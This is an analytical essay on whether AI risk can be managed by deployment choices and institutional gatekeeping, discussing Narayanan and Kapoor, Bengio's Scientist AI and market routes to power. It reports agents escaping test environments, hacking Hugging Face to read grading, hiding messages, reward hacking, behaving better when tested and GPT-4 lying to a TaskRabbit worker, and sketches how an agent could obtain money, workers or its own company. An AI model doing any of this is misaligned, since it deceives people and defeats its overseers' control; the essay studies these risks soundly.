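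Drexler still thought people would probably build general agents unless somebody prevented it, and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He hoped that by then, powerful services would help to contain the agents. Alexander wondered whether anyone could separate agency from thinking for long, since people learn partly by choosing what to read and whom to ask. Developers have since mostly built general models that can translate, write programs and plan. A customer often turns such a model into a specialised service just by limiting its instructions and permissions, and can remove those limits in an afternoon.

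In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing an AI system's goals as well as its actions. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions available to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be highly intelligent but has no affordances. They argue that most ways of losing control of an AI system require all three, so removing any one would prevent them.

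Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates explanations for a body of data and estimates how probable each is. The other uses those explanations to estimate the probability of an answer to a question, such as whether a drug will damage the liver given certain trial results. In the ideal version, each question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A forecast can still change what it predicts, as when an election poll affects turnout, so they would ask for the probability in an imagined world that the system's answers don't influence.

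This is a research plan, and real training would only approximate the ideal. Bengio and colleagues also explain how somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, enters the result, and asks again. They propose having another copy of the system estimate the harm each answer might do and withhold answers whose risk exceeds a set limit. They add that technical safeguards won't be enough without laws and treaties.

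### From language model to agent

Companies turn ordinary language models into agents in much the same way. Suppose a firm wants one to collect its unpaid invoices:

1. **Training:** A developer trains a model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks.
2. **Instruction:** The firm tells the model to get its overdue invoices paid.
3. **Tools:** A program around the model lets it request actions, such as searching the accounts or sending an email, and carries them out.
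4. **Loop:** The program adds the result of each action to the model's input and runs the model again, so the model can choose its next step in light of the last one.
5. **Memory:** The program saves notes, so the work can continue the next day.
6. **Permissions:** The firm decides which accounts the tools can reach, how much they can spend, and which actions need a person's approval.

On its own, the model can only draft a polite reminder, but giving it tools and running it in a loop lets it send a thousand, read the replies and decide whom to threaten with legal action.

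A firm that builds its own program around a model controls everything after training, while a firm that buys a finished agent mostly controls its instructions and permissions, because the seller has chosen the rest. Either firm can deny the agent access to the firm's bank account, and that access is a large part of the power such an agent could have. But a firm can only influence how its model was trained by choosing a different model.

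### How much autonomy people grant

Car engineers use a scale of automation from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a similar scale for AI, based on the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is.

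| Level | User's role | Example: booking a business trip |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator, who directs the work | Asks for a list of flights and books one |
| **2** | Collaborator, who shares the work | Chooses the flight while the agent finds a hotel |
| **3** | Consultant, whom the agent asks for advice | Answers questions about times and prices |
| **4** | Approver, who decides only risky or difficult matters | Approves the payment |
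| **5** | Observer, who can watch and stop the agent | Receives the itinerary afterwards |

The scale is a rough guide to danger because it leaves out what the agent can access. An agent that sorts holiday photos at level 5 is probably safer than one that runs a hospital's payroll at level 4.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how people used Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent usually worked alone for only a short time, but its longest stretches (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

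These figures give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Users set the level of autonomy themselves, and many seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is the kind of control the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends. But the figures can't show how closely anyone was watching. People also gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it, and their familiarity with it isn't evidence that it is safe.

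### Why agents tend to replace tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives two reasons to expect people to choose agents. One is that as AI gets faster, keeping a person involved slows the work by a larger factor. Suppose a model takes ten minutes to write some code and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Dropping the check would double the speed. If a better model writes the code in one minute, dropping the check cuts the job from eleven minutes to one, making it eleven times as fast.

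The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players used computers to help choose moves. At first, grandmasters made most of the choices and the computer caught their blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, mistakes introduced by the humans increasingly decided games.

The other reason is that agents should be better at thinking. A system that can choose what to read, which experiment to run and when to stop should learn more from the same effort than one that must use whatever data it is given. An agent can also do a tool's job by only giving advice. Gwern concludes that the best agent will always be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has learned when acting doesn't help.

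That conclusion is about task performance, and an agent that performs better can still cause worse accidents. Gwern concedes that laws or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that competition can also reward safety. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo has been more successful than less cautious rivals. They admit that the market did not reward safety in social media. When a car crashes, people know whom to blame, but it is very hard to show what harm a stream of recommended videos has done. AI agents will probably make mistakes of both kinds. Customers would soon notice if an agent booked the wrong flights, but might never notice if it rejected good job applicants.

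### What the developer has already decided

A firm that deploys an agent starts with a model somebody else has trained. To make models better at long tasks, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding and so strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Training on thousands of tasks this way also gives a model practice at getting round obstacles. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't make AI systems docile just by wanting to, because training them to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

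Bengio and colleagues describe how training can also produce the wrong goal. A model may behave as intended during training only because the goal it is pursuing happens to coincide with what people want. For example, a developer might reward the invoice model whenever an invoice ends up marked "paid". If the model can't edit the accounts during training, it has to collect the money. If a firm later lets it edit the accounts, the model may mark every invoice as paid without collecting anything. The firm's decision to give it that permission would be dangerous because of what the model learned in training.

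Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call reinforcement learning towards a single objective over a long period "notorious" for producing misaligned behaviour. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. But they predict that agents designed this way will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real situations.

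That was in April 2025, and agents have since become much more effective, at least at programming. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted fixes for them. Programs are easier to check than most work, so these results don't refute the prediction about open-ended situations. But it would be unwise to rely on agents being too ineffective to do harm.

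The deployment reply is therefore much stronger about autonomy than about goals. A firm can decide how much an agent does without approval, but the agent's tendencies come partly from its training. Similarly, the owner of a dog bred to chase sheep can keep it on a lead but can't choose what it wants to chase. This is one reason the AI Futures Project disputes that control can be enough without alignment (training AI systems to have the goals people intend).

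### Agents that nobody has released

Developers can run agents long before they sell them. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science (September 2026), and no customer had to deploy them first. Developers also have to give agents tools and realistic tasks to test whether they are safe.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and reached other systems. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

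If "deployment" is read narrowly, these incidents count against the claim that risk arises at deployment, because the agents were still being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that testing an agent with working tools is itself a deployment, with the developer as the user. The danger still came from running the agents, since model weights stored on a disk and never run would have done nothing.

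But this answer makes the reply less reassuring. If a model is deployed every time it runs with tools, risk arises at deployment almost by definition. The reply was reassuring because so many people stood between a new model and any harm, but customers and insurers mostly get involved after release. Before then, the decision may belong to a few employees of one company. The law may not apply then either. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act.

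The incidents also show that a choice about autonomy has to be enforced. The developers had chosen to keep the agents inside test environments, and the agents got out. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this a security failure, to be fixed with better barriers in several layers, and the companies did learn of these incidents and disclose them. But nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed, and barriers have to improve as fast as the agents do.

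In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if he is right about jobs, a dangerous laboratory accident could happen before the economy changes. Self-improvement would also probably begin inside an AI company, where outsiders have the least say over how much autonomy to allow.

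### Who makes the choice

People do choose how much autonomy to give AI systems, but they make these choices separately. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and end users as groups that could hold control. It generally recommends placing control at the lowest possible level to avoid concentrating power. It therefore supports open models, which anyone can download and run, but acknowledges that they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

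Anyone who downloads an open model can make every choice in the invoice example and can train the model further. The original developer can't take the model back. Falling costs will also give more people these choices. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

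Suppose 100 organisations could each build a certain kind of dangerous agent, and each independently has a 99% chance of deciding not to. The chance that none of them builds one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Boiler safety depends mostly on how careful the average owner is, because each failure is small, but if one agent could cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the least careful organisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race each other to deploy non-military AI carelessly, because a country with lax rules would suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons, partly because people feared accidents near their homes. This is a good reason for optimism about a faulty agent in a hospital or a bank, but a weaker one for agents that can reach computers elsewhere, as those in the test incidents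 did.

Bengio and colleagues think that only worldwide coordination can end the race to build more autonomous systems. They hope that AI without agency would make this easier by offering many of the benefits of agents, so countries and companies would lose less by agreeing to limits. Their hope depends on the size of the advantage Gwern attributes to agents. Companies might accept a rule that made their work a tenth slower, but one that made it eleven times slower would give each company a strong reason to cheat.

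## Whether capability brings power only when institutions grant it

An agent whose builders ignored every limit on autonomy would still begin with no money, accounts or legal authority. Narayanan and Kapoor's second reply to the objection about goals is that the agent would get these only if people gave them to it. Banks decide who can move money, hospitals decide who can prescribe drugs, and regulators decide who can run a nuclear power station. If these controls work, an AI system's goals matter much less than the objection assumes, because a system with bad goals and no power can't do much to achieve them.

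The reply that capability brings power only when institutions grant it is false as a strict rule, since burglars get into houses without anyone's permission. It is more plausible for large amounts of power, such as control of a country, which usually depend on many people's cooperation.

### From capability to power

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that the important question about AI is its power, not its intelligence. People today have nearly the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can dam rivers and change the climate. The essay attributes the difference to accumulated knowledge and tools, and counts AI among the tools. It argues that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it.

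In this view, people lose control of AI only if rising capability gives AI systems great power and those systems then act against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from becoming powerful, so they try to give the systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that good goals can be guaranteed and would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful. Similarly, an employer who distrusts a brilliant accountant can try to improve his character or keep him away from the company's bank account.

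Some people argue that presidents are rarely the cleverest people in their countries and have power because millions of others accept their authority. Richard Trevithick pioneered the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. The same idea is the title of The Ezra Klein Show's podcast interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

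*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people don't have to be physicists because they can hire them. It argues that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power, and expects AI systems to be able to hire both people and other AI systems. Trevithick's story also supports the critics more than it seems to. If power comes from many capable people working together, then a million cooperating copies of a model are more like a whole country, such as Britain, than a single inventor like Trevithick.

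The essay also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. This is a good objection, since an airline passenger can cross an ocean in a few hours without being able to land the plane.

The AI Futures Project borrows a joke to answer the complaint that nobody can define intelligence precisely. By the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a person, since "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet obviously is. The reply seems right about intelligence. But even a jumbo jet needs permission to take off, so the reply doesn't undermine the distinction between capability and power.

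### Talking the gatekeepers round

Gatekeeping would offer little protection if AI could persuade any official to do anything. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that subjects in persuasion experiments usually have too little to lose. In some experiments, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they donated a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

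*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events are already proving this prediction wrong. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The essay also cites several suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. This evidence is harder to dismiss because the people involved came to grave harm. Still, a lonely person in distress is in a very different position from a bank official who has colleagues, procedures and time to think.

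The prediction may also matter less than it seems, because gatekeepers often have good reasons of their own to give an AI agent power. For example, a manager might let an agent approve refunds because it saves the company £50,000 a year. As far as the manager can tell, this is in the company's interest, so the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone.

### Earning trust on small tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI systems power gradually, because a system must first prove itself on small tasks. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips when sent to get them would never be given a more important job.

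Their best example is the self-driving car. Better software let companies test their cars in more realistic traffic, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself. The process took more than two decades for cars, because a crash can kill someone and each round of testing could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

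Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, they and several colleagues have proposed that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that books 98 out of 100 trips correctly could still make a serious error on one of the other two, such as booking a flight to the wrong continent.

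### What a thousand successes prove

How much trust should a clean record earn? Suppose an agent that pays invoices makes 1,000 trial payments without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, and each payment is independent of the others, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)^1000

A high failure rate would make the record very unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

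p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 3/1000 = 0.3%

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In the general version, which statisticians call the rule of three, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
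| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit is a cautious figure rather than a best guess. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after 1,000 trials without a failure, the probability that the next payment fails is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. At that rate, about 1,000 in every million payments would still be wrong.

Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm each failure does. A hospital can't undo 3,000 fatal doses the way a bank can reverse 3,000 payments sent to the wrong supplier. If a single failure could kill millions of people, even one failure in a million uses would be far too many, and it would take about three million trials without a failure to establish that the rate was no higher than that.

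Narayanan and Kapoor are right that gradual adoption gives organisations a good way to find common faults. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%. It has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, but only about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000. A company that moves from a small test to a larger one, and only then to ordinary use, will therefore almost certainly discover the fault while the payments are still small.

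### When the trial differs from the job

The rule of three assumes that the system will fail as often in ordinary use as it did in the trials. This can be wrong even for software that has no goals. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a program from the company Epic for predicting which hospital patients would develop sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. In the tests, it was therefore partly predicting sepsis that a doctor had already noticed.

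More trials of the same kind wouldn't have exposed that mistake. The essay's second example is Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved very strangely in long conversations because its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for long.

An agent with goals could create such a difference by itself. For example, it might handle every payment below £10,000 correctly and steal all larger ones. A trial of a thousand small payments would put its failure rate on those below 0.3%, but would provide no evidence about large payments, where it fails every time. If 1% of its next million payments are large, it will steal 10,000 of them, although the trial suggested at most 3,000 failures. The agent might have learned this behaviour by accident, or worked out that stealing small sums would ruin its chance to steal large ones.

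The same problem arises if an agent can recognise a trial, whatever the size of the payments. In 2025, researchers reported that leading models could often detect when they were being tested and sometimes behaved better as a result.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception of this kind a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which no employer can do with a dishonest clerk, and that better AI helps people detect deception. A company could also test the agent with a fake £1 million payment. This is a sensible precaution as long as the agent can't tell the payment is fake, but more capable agents will probably be harder to fool.

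Some bank clerks are honest with small sums and dishonest with large ones, so banks don't rely on a clerk's record alone. They require two signatures for a large payment and send in auditors. Companies can apply the same precautions to AI agents, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends several layers of them. But two clerks are different people with different temptations. If copies of one model provide both signatures, the second is a much weaker check, and if another copy does the audit, the bank may have no independent check at all.

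### Adoption that goes around institutions

All of this assumes that an institution runs the trial. Scott Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful users, although the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital buying a program to predict sepsis holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion can type the case into ChatGPT.

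Alexander, who is a doctor himself, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that this fits what he sees among his colleagues. The AI Futures Project reply lists similar figures for other professions:

- Among legal professionals, use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, according to a 2024 study.
- In a survey of programmers, 62% already used AI to help them write code.
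- In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and the reply predicted that they would only rise. Microsoft's chief executive said that AI was then writing 30% of the company's code. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic makes Claude, so it is not a typical company, but it is one of the companies where a loss of control would matter most.

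Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against reading too much into such numbers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of influence. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that Donald Trump's new tariffs might have come from a chatbot. Four popular chatbots had suggested much the same formula when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denied it. If the tariffs did come from a chatbot, a few minutes' use of it affected trade with most of the world.

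The surveys count anyone who uses AI, including a lawyer who only asks it to tidy up a letter, so they exaggerate how many decisions people have handed over. A doctor who consults a chatbot also keeps the medical licence and the legal responsibility, so the chatbot gains no legal authority.

In practice, the chatbot may gain some power. A doctor who checks every suggestion has a useful adviser, but a busy doctor who accepts nearly all of them is letting the chatbot choose the treatment. The hospital might not know which is happening, and it never tested the chatbot on easy cases first. Informal adoption therefore bypasses the trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, even though a licensed doctor still signs the prescription.

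But bold users can only give an AI agent control of what they have. A reckless hobbyist can give an agent his email account and his savings, but not the electricity grid. So it matters a great deal who the bold users are. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using their own models. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the department also asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes", which could include autonomous weapons.

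Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay, so none of this contradicts their prediction. But it does make their prediction less reassuring, because an army has more power to hand over than any hospital or bank, and military secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know what the army tested before handing it over.

### Access that nobody granted

An agent can also get access by breaking in. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the best-known case, one of the escapes from test environments that OpenAI disclosed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to exchange messages their instructions didn't allow, or attacked a software repository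 and tried to upload malicious code to it.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had decided to give the agents access. The agents got it because they were good at hacking, so these incidents are small counterexamples to the claim that capability brings power only when an institution grants it. Reading a grading scheme gives an agent far less power than controlling a company would, and Kapoor and Narayanan stress that the agents were far from causing serious harm and incompetent at covering their tracks.

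But theft can bring in large sums. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea, so those hackers had a state to shelter them and help them launder the money. An escaped AI agent would not have that support.

Kapoor and Narayanan now write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This concession is significant because the argument from small tasks depends on organisations being careful. They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

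They also single out hacking as an urgent danger because agents can do it by themselves. Most other routes to power require a person's help at some point. An agent that designed a dangerous virus, for example, would still need somebody to make the DNA, and a supplier can refuse a suspicious order. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends concentrating defences against biological weapons at this stage, on the purchase and screening of materials. Hacking requires no such approval, so an agent capable of finding a security flaw in a computer can use it to get in.

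Gatekeeping is therefore weakest where software alone decides who gets in, and stronger where a person has to deliver goods or sign a document. But an agent with money might be able to pay people to do those things, and it is unclear whether gatekeeping would still work then.

### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The statement grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

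Both camps accept that nobody has solved alignment and that, on the current path, AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. They would not give current AI systems sole control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making.

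This is in effect an endorsement of gatekeeping by people who disagree about almost everything in the longer term. It also weakens the argument from small tasks. If evaluations often miss misalignment, a good record isn't enough to qualify a system for a critical job, and gatekeepers need a reason other than past failure to refuse it.

The two camps still disagree about how long refusing to give AI power will work, because the forecasters expect every control except alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project reply compares the problem to espionage, where a good password keeps out an ordinary criminal but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent locks and passwords but still worry that their own employees may be working for the other side.

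Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful if, within the next decade, somebody developed and deployed AI that matched the best people at virtually every task. They don't expect this to happen, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world. The forecasters say it might one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe, but they think nobody is close to being able to show this.

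### Whether the gatekeepers want to keep the gates

The statement is about what people *should* do, and a year later the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people would want to do it. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

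Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei argued AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, adds that Amodei accused his rivals of relying on slogans, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei.

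All four leaders publicly opposed letting AI rule, which is mildly reassuring. But such statements are easy to make, and each company had an obvious interest in looking more responsible than its competitors. According to The Straits Times, Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject, which Axios had quoted. The views Axios attributed to Anthropic employees may be better evidence, since employees have less reason to reassure the public, but nobody knows how many of them hold those views.

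These leaders are also only some of the gatekeepers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies much more on the hospitals, banks and regulators that decide whether to use what AI companies sell. Those organisations seldom face a choice as stark as whether to surrender control.

Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is less clear for an AI system that a city uses to sort housing applications. At first the system completes a task, because an official reads each application and makes the decision. If the official later approves whatever the system recommends, the system is in effect deciding who gets a home. The city council could get to that point by approving one useful task after another, without ever voting to let AI govern.

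## Whether gatekeeping survives when AI acts through markets

A city council has to approve each task it hands to an AI system, but a seller in a market approves only the sale. Suppose an AI agent with £20,000 rents computers from one company, hires a translator through another and buys advertising from a third. Each seller checks that the payment is good, but none considers how much power the agent should have, even though the three purchases together give it much more power within a day.

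This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that a capable system gets power only if institutions grant it. The reply works best for a hospital or a regulator, which reviews a whole application before approving it. But a sale also depends on institutions, because banks move the money and courts enforce the contract. Some of these institutions can refuse an AI agent at the start, and others can cut it off later.

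### Money, workers and a legal identity

Banks have to identify their customers, and an AI agent has no identity documents, so it normally spends from a person's or company's account. In 2025 Visa, Mastercard and Google each announced systems that, roughly, give the agent a substitute card number or a signed permission that works only within limits the customer has set, such as £200 for one flight. Meta launched a shopping assistant, Muse, in September 2026. According to Meta's announcement, quoted in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Muse stores payment details so that the agent can use them without seeing them. The bank, the card company or the shop can refuse any payment, and the customer can withdraw the permission. These controls are strong as long as the customer wants to stop the agent.

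Denying an AI a cryptocurrency wallet is much harder. A wallet is essentially a long secret number that a program can generate in a fraction of a second, and anyone who knows the number can spend the money. In 2025 the exchange Coinbase published x402, a method for programs to pay websites automatically in digital dollars. Sellers can refuse these payments, and exchanges can refuse to convert the money into ordinary currency. Tether and Circle, which issue the main digital dollars, can also freeze the tokens at a particular address, but nobody can freeze bitcoin this way. An agent still needs a computer to run on. If the only copy of its secret number is on a rented computer and the owner wipes the machine, nobody can spend the money.

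It takes little for an AI to hire people. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers had it recruit a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 answered that it had poor eyesight. The testers operated the website for it, but more recent agents need less help. One running a café in Stockholm placed its own job advertisements on LinkedIn, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. A job website can close an agent's account, and workers can turn down the job or leave, though those who need the wages may not ask who or what is paying them.

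An agent might even get a company of its own. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already makes this possible:

1. A person sets up a limited liability company and becomes its only member.
2. The person signs an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person puts money into the company and resigns, and the agreement provides for the company to carry on without members.

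The company could then own property, sign contracts and sue people under the program's direction. Some states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argues the agreement can override this rule, or two such companies could own each other. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer think Bayern misreads the statutes and courts wouldn't agree with him. Registration offices mostly check the form and the fee, so the more serious obstacle would be a bank that asks who controls the company. A court could also dissolve the company later.

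In 2018 Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, worried that states would not forbid such companies because states compete for registration business. One permissive state would be enough, since a company registered there can generally operate in the others.

### Five hundred chances to be accepted

The same thing can happen with sellers. Suppose 500 companies rent out computers, and each independently refuses a certain agent with probability 0.99. The chance that at least one accepts it is

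1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

Although all 500 companies are strict, an average of five would accept the agent, so it would almost certainly get its computers. If each of the five noticed its mistake and closed the account after a month, the agent could still move from one to the next for about five months.

A single shared chokepoint greatly lowers the agent's chance of success. Suppose all 500 companies take payment through the same banking system, which blocks the agent with probability 0.9. The agent gets its computers only if the banks let it through and at least one company accepts it. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.993, or about 10%, and adding another 10,000 computer companies would barely raise it.

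But a few companies that take payment some other way, such as in bitcoin, can undo much of the protection. If *k* of the 500 do so, the chance becomes

0.1 × (1 − 0.99^500) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.99^k)

| Companies outside the banking system | Chance that the agent gets computers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 500 | 99% |

The history of WikiLeaks shows both effects. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables, Amazon stopped hosting its website, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to it. WikiLeaks said this cost it 95% of its revenue. But it found other hosts, started taking bitcoin in 2011, and survived.

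The numbers in the calculation are invented, and real companies don't decide independently. Many use the same fraud-detection services, so 500 refusals may reflect a single decision. This makes it less likely that some careless company lets the agent in, but an agent with a stolen identity that fools the shared service could get in almost anywhere.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) identifies cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions as the main gatekeepers for AI agents. The paper is mostly about fairness between users, and it warns that chokepoints make people dependent on whoever controls them. A bank with the power to block dangerous agents could also use it against a competitor's agents.

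An agent that can shop around needs only one lenient seller, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because they prefer to spread control widely. They could answer that banks already check customers' identities without a new authority over AI. That is a fair answer for ordinary money, but less so for cryptocurrency.

### Shops and cafés run by AI

An agent that earns money can keep buying what it needs, and several experiments have tested whether AI agents can run a business. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shop and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

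Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

By December the shop was doing much better. Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the company switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools and made it look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks that lost money became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

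People still had to keep the agents within the law. The two agents were about to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions when an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until somebody told it that it had no authority to employ anyone. Anthropic had withheld the means to make purchases, so a human checked each one.

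Journalists at the Wall Street Journal treated the agent in their office less gently. It started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism.

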